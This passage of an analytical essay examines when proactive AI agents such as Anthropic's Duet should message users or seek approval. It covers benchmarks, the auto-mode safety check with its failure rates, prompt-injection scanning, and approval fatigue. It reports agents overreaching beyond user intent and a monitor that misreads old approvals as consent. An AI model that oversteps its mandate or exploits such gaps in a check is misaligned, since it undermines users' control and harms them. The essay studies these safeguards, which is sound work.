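Tag's strong preference for silence makes more sense in a group than in one person's inbox. A needless post in a channel of 12 people bothers all 12. If it does each of them 1 unit of harm and a miss still does 9 in total, the threshold for speaking rises from 10% to 12/21, or 57%. A miss may hurt a whole team more than it hurts one person, but somebody else on the team often notices the problem. Perhaps nobody else reads the café owner's email, in which case no colleague will mention the job candidate's deadline if Duet stays silent.

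When Claude repeatedly finds it has nothing to add to a channel, it stops following that channel until someone mentions Claude by name. This would be risky in an inbox, because the people who write to the owner usually don't know Duet exists and can't prompt it to start following again. For example, a supplier that has sent only newsletters for a year may then announce a product recall.

Colleagues in a work channel also have little reason to fake urgency, while marketers do it constantly in emails. Duet has to ignore a shop's "final notice" about a sale without ignoring a real one from the tax office.

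Duet has one advantage over Tag because it can put doubtful items in the brief. But Tag can read more, because the extra context it uses doesn't count toward customers' limits, while Duet's checks do.

### Can a smaller model decide when to speak?

Liu and colleagues tested the opposite of Anthropic's change to Tag by moving the decision from the language model to a much smaller model, which they call a controller. Training adjusts only 1.16 million of the controller's parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, whereas even a small language model has hundreds of millions.

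The controller works from a graph of the user's activity. Each event, such as editing a file, links to the files, programs and web pages involved, and to the events just before and after it. If someone edits the same script three times and looks up an error message in between, the graph connects these events through the script. The controller combines information along the links to produce a score between 0 and 1 for whether the user needs help now, and a ranking of the files and pages the help should be about. When the score is at least 0.5, a language model receives the recent activity and the ranking and writes a suggestion.

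On the benchmark from Lu and colleagues' 2024 study, the controller raised the F1 scores of the 14 language models by 3.1 to 46 points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had been offering help almost constantly, gained the most. Its precision rose from 15% to 57%, while its recall fell from 99% to 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had offered help too rarely, and the controller raised its recall from 71% to over 97%.

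Most of this improvement doesn't come from better timing. The researchers compared the full system with several versions that were missing one or more of its parts.

| Compared with | Average F1 gain |
|---|---|
| The language model in its usual setup | 16.7 points |
| The language model deciding for itself, with similar instructions about style | 12.7 points |
| The controller with a random list of files and pages | 8.6 points |
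| The controller's list, but with an offer of help at every event | 3.2 points |

Only the last row isolates the effect of deciding when to speak. Telling the language model what its suggestion should be about helped considerably more. But an agent has little reason to stay silent in this benchmark, because annotators rejected every possible offer at only about 14% of events. Timing should matter more in an inbox, where most emails don't require a message to the user.

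Another test measured timing directly. Given one event where the user needed help and one where the user didn't, the controller scored the first higher 73.8% of the time, against 66.8% for the best language model and 50% for guessing. It was less accurate at recognising events where any offer would be unwelcome, at 63.9% against the best language model's 59.7%. These scores are modest, and the last comparison depends on only about 33 unwelcome events. The language models tested here were also small versions of Qwen, so the results don't show whether the controller has better timing than a model like Opus 5.5.

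### Timing over several days

Oh and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks. Their Proactivity-Gym has ten scenarios, in each of which an agent helps a simulated user over 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they want the agent to do without asking. Later events depend on what the agent has done, and sometimes the right choice is to do nothing because the need has passed. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and various harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions.

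Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than the one in Duet, did best. It scored 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work, but only 51.7% for timing. Good timing meant doing urgent work first and putting off competing tasks. Every other model scored below 20% for timing. Opus 5 went exactly as far as the user wanted 52.4% of the time.

The timing score is an imperfect guide to Duet because it is more about when to do work than whether to send a message. Oh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning in the main tests. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from none to the highest setting, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but the measures of trust levelled off.

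Timing also depended on the harness, the software around the model. Opus 5's timing score rose by 21.1% when it was moved from Claude Code to OpenClaw. The judgement Anthropic attributes to Opus 5.5 presumably also depends on Duet's software.

Two language models rated how much a user would trust each agent. They gave Opus 5 scores of 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence and 4.72 for understandability, even though it overstepped or fell short of what the user wanted almost half the time. People were much less forgiving. When 30 participants read logs of a simulated week, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after the agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started again. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last action as appropriate.

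The logs were about agents that acted without approval, and a needless message might do less damage than an unapproved action. But the gap is a reason for any company to be careful when it has language models grade its agent. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or models apply the rubric for Tag.

### When to stay silent in a group

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, studied whether an agent should join a group conversation, a decision very close to Tag's. They collected 3,244 decision points, 2,444 from real meetings and GitHub discussions and 800 from synthetic conversations. At half of these points, the agent should have stayed silent. ProACT first has a language model check whether the group has a problem it isn't already solving, such as a forgotten budget limit or an argument going in circles. The model writes a message only after this check. In the baseline, the same model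 wrote the next reply without the check.

With GPT-5.4, the baseline spoke at every point that called for silence, while ProACT spoke at 39.3%. Another model judged ProACT's behaviour appropriate at 89.6% of these points, up from 65.2%. An agent that always replies is an easy baseline to beat, but ProACT improved all five models in the study without training any of them. A general model's timing can therefore get much better if it is instructed to decide whether to speak before deciding what to write.

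ProACT also stayed silent at about 28% of the points labeled as needing a message. The judge accepted 83.5% of these silences, often because people in the group were already fixing the problem. ProACT's miss rate was about 28% if the labels are right, or 4.7% if the judge is right.

A test split evenly between cases that call for speaking and cases that call for silence makes an agent look better than it would in a real channel. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 messages call for a contribution. At the rates in this test, ProACT would speak after about 36 of those 50 and after 373 of the other 950, so fewer than one in ten of its posts would follow a message that called for one. The judge would accept many of the extra posts but could reject as many as 99. An inbox has a similar imbalance, which a test of Duet would have to reproduce.

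### One model or two

Anthropic removed a small, separate decision model from Tag and reports better timing, while Liu and colleagues added one and found better suggestions. These results are compatible because Tag's old classifier received only a single message, while Liu and colleagues' controller uses the history of a whole session. Anthropic changed both what makes the decision and the information it receives, so its 30% figure doesn't show which change helped.

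The best argument for relying on a general model is that importance often depends on what a message means. Duet can recognise that a delayed espresso machine might spoil a health inspection only if it knows what inspectors look for. Proactivity-Gym gives this argument some support, since larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family on every measure, including timing. Duet may therefore improve whenever Anthropic releases a better model. A small controller would have to learn about late invoices and job offers from many labelled examples, and the most realistic examples are in people's private email.

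The main advantage of a separate model is that it produces a score, which a developer can compare with an adjustable threshold. A user who wants fewer messages could move a slider, much as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds. With a general model, the user has to write an instruction such as "only tell me about really important things", which the model may not interpret as the user intended.

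The threshold can also stay the same when the language model changes. Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for four language models and applied it to a fifth, which lowered F1 by an average of only 0.4 points compared with the fifth model's own best threshold. When Anthropic replaces Opus 5.5 in Duet, the new model may classify different things as urgent, and users could start getting more or fewer messages without anyone intending it.

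The small model is also faster and cheaper to run. The controller takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while a language model that drafted a suggestion before deciding took almost four seconds. The difference matters little for an agent that checks accounts a few times a day, but a small model could check each email as it arrived and call Opus 5.5 only for the promising ones, which would shorten the delay between checks.

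A score is useful for the threshold formula only if it is a real probability, meaning that items scored at 10% matter one time in ten. The controller's scores differ from the actual frequencies by 33 percentage points on average, and a constant score of 50% would have done better on the Brier score, another standard measure of accuracy. Developers can correct such scores if they have enough real outcomes to compare them with. The language models' scores were even less accurate, so asking Opus 5.5 for a probability wouldn't automatically solve the problem.

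A general model seems better for Duet's final decision, because Duet makes few decisions each day and they depend heavily on meaning. Anthropic could still have the model record how likely each item is to matter and how much harm a delay would do, then apply a threshold that the user can change. A separate small model would make the most sense as a first filter. The filter's threshold would have to be low, since Opus 5.5 would never receive the emails it discarded.

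### Why misses are harder to notice

A miss is harder to notice than a false alarm, which arrives on the user's phone. The Verge's reporter could tell at once that Duet's reminder about the article was premature. To find a miss, a user has to come across the item some other way and realise that Duet should have mentioned it. Even then, the cause may not be obvious. For example, if the job candidate takes the other offer, the owner may assume that she preferred it.

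Trust makes this worse, because the people who rely on Duet most are the least likely to find what it missed.

The same problem affects a developer's data. According to TecStudio, Duet presents suggestions as cards that users can accept or dismiss with a swipe. Each swipe gives Anthropic feedback on a suggestion Duet made, but there is no card for an email Duet decided not to mention. Tang and colleagues list accepting, ignoring, correcting and undoing among the kinds of feedback an agent can learn from, and nearly all of these require the agent to have acted first.

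This could mislead a developer. Suppose 1,000 new items reach a group of users, 40 of them matter, and the users notice every false alarm but only 30% of misses. The developer then makes the agent stricter.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 50 | 25 |
| Messages about something that mattered | 30 | 20 |
| Share of messages that users accept | 60% | 80% |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 |
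| Misses | 10 | 20 |
| Misses that users notice | 3 | 6 |
| Errors that users can report | 23 | 11 |
| Harm, at 1 per false alarm and 9 per miss | 110 | 185 |

Misses have doubled and total harm has risen by more than two-thirds. The change still looks like a success in user feedback, because users accept more of the messages and have half as many errors to report. If the developer trained the agent on this feedback, it could send fewer and fewer messages.

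A developer who counted ignored messages as false alarms would overestimate the number of false alarms, which would again favour a stricter agent. If Duet mentions the candidate's deadline and the owner immediately phones her, the card may stay untouched, and the message may look useless even though the owner acted on it.

Tang and colleagues argue that neither acceptance rates nor F1 alone is enough to judge whether a proactive agent is worth having. They call for counterfactual evidence, meaning evidence of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. For Duet, the simplest version would be to show users some items it left out and ask whether it should have mentioned them.

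This takes effort because misses are rare among the items the agent leaves out. In the example, the original agent leaves out 950 items, and only ten of them matter. A random sample of 100 of those items would contain about one miss on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none.

Anthropic could find misses faster by checking the items Duet nearly mentioned, which is easier if the model records a score for each. Anthropic could also add one such item, chosen at random, to some morning briefs. An unneeded line takes the user a second or two to read, and if users often acted on the added items, Anthropic would know that Duet was staying silent too often.

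## What Duet may do while the user is away

Duet also interrupts people to ask for approval before it acts, even when it has no news for them. The café owner may have known about the Chicago health permit for weeks and will still get an approval request when the $640 is due.

An approval request is needless if the user would have agreed anyway. Acting without asking when the user would have refused is usually a worse error, since nobody can take back an email, for example, once it has arrived.

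A request also protects the user only if the user reads it. Let $q$ be the probability that the action is a mistake, $h$ the harm it would do, $r$ the probability that the user notices the mistake when asked, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

$$q\,r\,h > c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a $640 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, that the money is lost if it is, and that the half minute the owner spends reviewing an approval request is worth 50 cents. If the owner would always notice the mistake, the request saves $6.40 on average and is well worth sending. If the owner would notice it only one time in 20, the request saves an average of 32 cents, which is less than the owner's time is worth.

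### Four groups of actions

Anthropic sets out Duet's limits in *Claude Duet Safety, Privacy, and Security*, which sorts its actions into four groups. Pogorelec reports that the same rules apply to background routines, even when Duet finds the work itself.

| | Examples | If the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Done without asking | Reading email, summarising a contract, drafting a refund | Duet finishes the work |
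| Left to an automated check | Routine messages | Duet goes ahead if the check finds that the action fits what the user wants |
| Put to the user | Payments, new accounts, deletions, messages that may be sensitive | Duet waits |
| Refused | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, using someone else's account | Duet doesn't do it, even with approval |

The automated check covers every action Duet takes on the user's behalf. Payments and new accounts also need the user's approval each time, even if the user has agreed before.

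Elsewhere in Claude, users can choose whether each of a tool's actions runs freely, needs approval or stays blocked, as Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents explains. Duet, by contrast, has no "don't ask again" setting, according to a Taiwanese developer's summary of Anthropic's safety page. The summary also lists signing documents among the actions that need approval.

The refusals can stop Duet from helping when the user needs it. If payroll is due on Friday and the money is in the savings account, Duet can warn the owner but can't move it. But the refusal also means that the owner can't approve a bad transfer by tapping the wrong button in a hurry. Of the protections in the table, only a refusal works equally well when the user isn't paying attention and when the automated check is wrong about what the user wants.

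### Which messages need approval

The safety page requires approval for *potentially sensitive* messages, so Duet can send others without asking. Anthropic's launch announcement is less specific. It promises that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", which could mean that it asks before every message.

The sample on Anthropic's product page fits this narrower rule. After the owner pays for the permit, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection date, and the page shows no approval request for that message. But when the owner tells Duet to send the investor deck to Elena at Harbor Ventures, Duet writes the email and asks, "Send from you?"

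The question about Elena matters even though the owner has just asked for the email. The owner asked Duet to send only the deck, but Duet added a link to the data room, which by then holds 25 of the company's documents. An owner who agrees without reading the draft may share all of them. That may be fine with an investor who is about to decide, but it is a much bigger step than sending 12 or 13 slides.

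The message to the county contains nothing confidential, but it asks for an inspection before the espresso machine arrives, which may be too early. A rule about sensitive messages doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. Asking the owner to approve the message might have prevented it, but only if the owner remembered the delivery date.

Many messages fall somewhere between these two. An interview invitation to Jenn, the job candidate, gives away little, but it commits the owner's afternoon.

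### Following the $640

Duet can notice the outstanding permit and fill in the county's form without the owner. Submitting the form gives the company's details to the county, which may be why the brief says the permit needs the owner's OK as well as the money.

A login page could stop this work much earlier. If the county's website requires a new account, Duet has to ask before creating one. Duet also can't see passwords. Users type them into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts them and sends them straight to the cloud browser. If the website requires a password overnight, the task will probably still be half finished in the morning.

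For the fee, Duet shows a card with the amount, purpose and payment method. The owner can choose "Not now" or approve the payment in Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to the Taiwanese summary, such a wallet supplies a one-time virtual card that works only for that merchant and amount. If Duet entered $6,400 on the county's website by mistake, the payment should fail, even if the owner hadn't noticed the extra zero.

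The payment card is much less helpful for judging the form. An owner who sees $640 for a county health permit knows enough to approve the fee but can't tell whether Duet entered 40 seats instead of 60. If that mistake delayed the opening by a week, it would probably cost far more than the fee. Pogorelec reports that, for actions in general, the request shows what Duet proposes to do, where it will go, including every recipient, and what it contains, but the owner still has to open the form and read it.

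### The automated check

The program that judges whether an action fits the user's intent comes from Claude Code, where it is part of a setting called auto mode. In auto mode, it replaces most of the approval requests that programmers used to answer themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. Actions that only read or search skip it. For most others, a second model receives the user's messages and the action Claude proposes. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the case before deciding again. If it still blocks the action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to turn to the user.

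The second model doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages Claude has read, which makes it harder to mislead but gives it less information to judge by. If Duet sends a payment reminder to an address the owner has never mentioned, the second model can't determine whether the address came from an invoice or Duet made it up.

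An email or web page may contain text meant to steer an agent away from what its user wants. In Claude Code, another program scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Duet's approval card is also outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can answer it.

In Claude Code, the check treats anything Claude chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't permit Claude to start fixing. Applied strictly to Duet, this rule would block nearly everything it starts by itself beyond reading and drafting. Duet could act on standing instructions, such as "always confirm deliveries with the dairy", or ask the user more often. Anthropic may also have loosened the rule for Duet, but its announcement describes the check as the same safeguard that stops Claude Code from "taking steps you didn't ask for".

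In March 2026, Anthropic tested the check on programming work. The test used 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
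| Artificial data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look nearly eliminates needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many bad actions. The 17% figure comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

That compromise makes sense for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day. Duet probably takes far fewer actions that need checking. At 20 a day, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 12 a week, and the full check about one every 12 days. Some owners might accept several needless blocks a week in return for fewer unwanted emails, especially if Duet could fix most of the blocked messages without asking the owner. These figures are only a rough guide, because error rates for office work may be quite different.

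In most of the bad actions that got through, the check had flagged the danger but treated something the user had said as consent, sometimes an earlier approval of a similar action. Duet's single thread could make this mistake more common, because after a few months it will contain many old approvals. For example, an owner who let Duet chase one late customer in October hasn't agreed to let it chase every late customer in December.

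### The check on sensitive information

Duet has a separate classifier that looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages and in files it uploads through the browser, because a message can fit the user's intent and still contain something it shouldn't.

Duet is instructed never to share passwords or other credentials, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. Sharing other private information, such as health or financial details, requires the user's explicit consent. An instruction to send the information can count as consent, as when the user writes "send our third-quarter figures to the accountant". If Duet instead finds the accountant's request during a background check, it has no such instruction and must ask the user.

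The strict rule could get in the way of ordinary business. Many invoices include the seller's bank account number so that the customer can pay. If the rule covers the user's own invoices, Duet would have to remove that number before sending one. Similarly, if a permit form asks for the owner's driving licence number, the owner would have to fill in that field.

When the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for approval. A false alarm therefore tends to interrupt the user again, and a careless user may approve an email that no longer contains what the recipient asked for. Anthropic acknowledges that during the preview the checks may flag harmless messages and miss sensitive ones. A missed message does more damage if Duet could send it without approval, because nobody else reads it first.

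### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is a good reason to doubt that having Duet ask about more things would make it safer.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, programmers using Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so even someone who read every one carefully might approve 97% of them.

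Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on careless approval of permission requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

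The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. If café owners read approval requests the way these testers did, asking them would catch about one in 20 of the mistakes that the check missed.

Café owners probably read more carefully than that, at least when money is involved. The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and a programming command is harder to understand than a $640 fee. Claude Code's users are also much more critical when they have a real choice to make. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejected plans must have been matters of taste, but even then the users had to look at the plan to reject it.

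Real sessions showed a pattern similar to the experiment's, though less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

If an owner's attention falls fast enough as requests increase, asking about everything prevents less harm than asking about a few things. Suppose Duet plans 200 actions in a month, ten of which are payments. One payment is a $640 mistake, and four of the non-payment actions are $20 mistakes. If Duet asks only about payments and the owner catches a wrong one 80% of the time, the owner prevents $512 of harm on average. If Duet asks about all 200 actions, the owner has to catch 71% of the mistakes to do as well, and is interrupted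 190 more times.

By the same reasoning, Duet may ask about too many payments. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, asking about a $9 subscription saves at most nine cents on average, and it makes the owner a little more likely to approve the next request without reading it, which may be for $640. A monthly allowance for small payments to familiar suppliers would avoid these requests. But a rule with no exceptions is easier to understand, and an agent that could make small payments without approval might repeat the same mistake many times before anyone noticed.

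Anthropic warns that too many requests "teach people to tap through them" and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks. On 22 October, the day after Duet opened, it announced that auto mode, which makes fewer requests, would become the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

Duet could also send fewer requests and still get every approval it needs. The three interview invitations in the sample brief could share one request, since the owner will want to see the times together. Requests that aren't urgent could wait for the morning brief, when the owner is already reading. Neither change would help with a supplier's discount that ends at midnight. If Duet finds the offer at 9 p.m. and the owner's phone is off, the rule on payments means the company pays full price.
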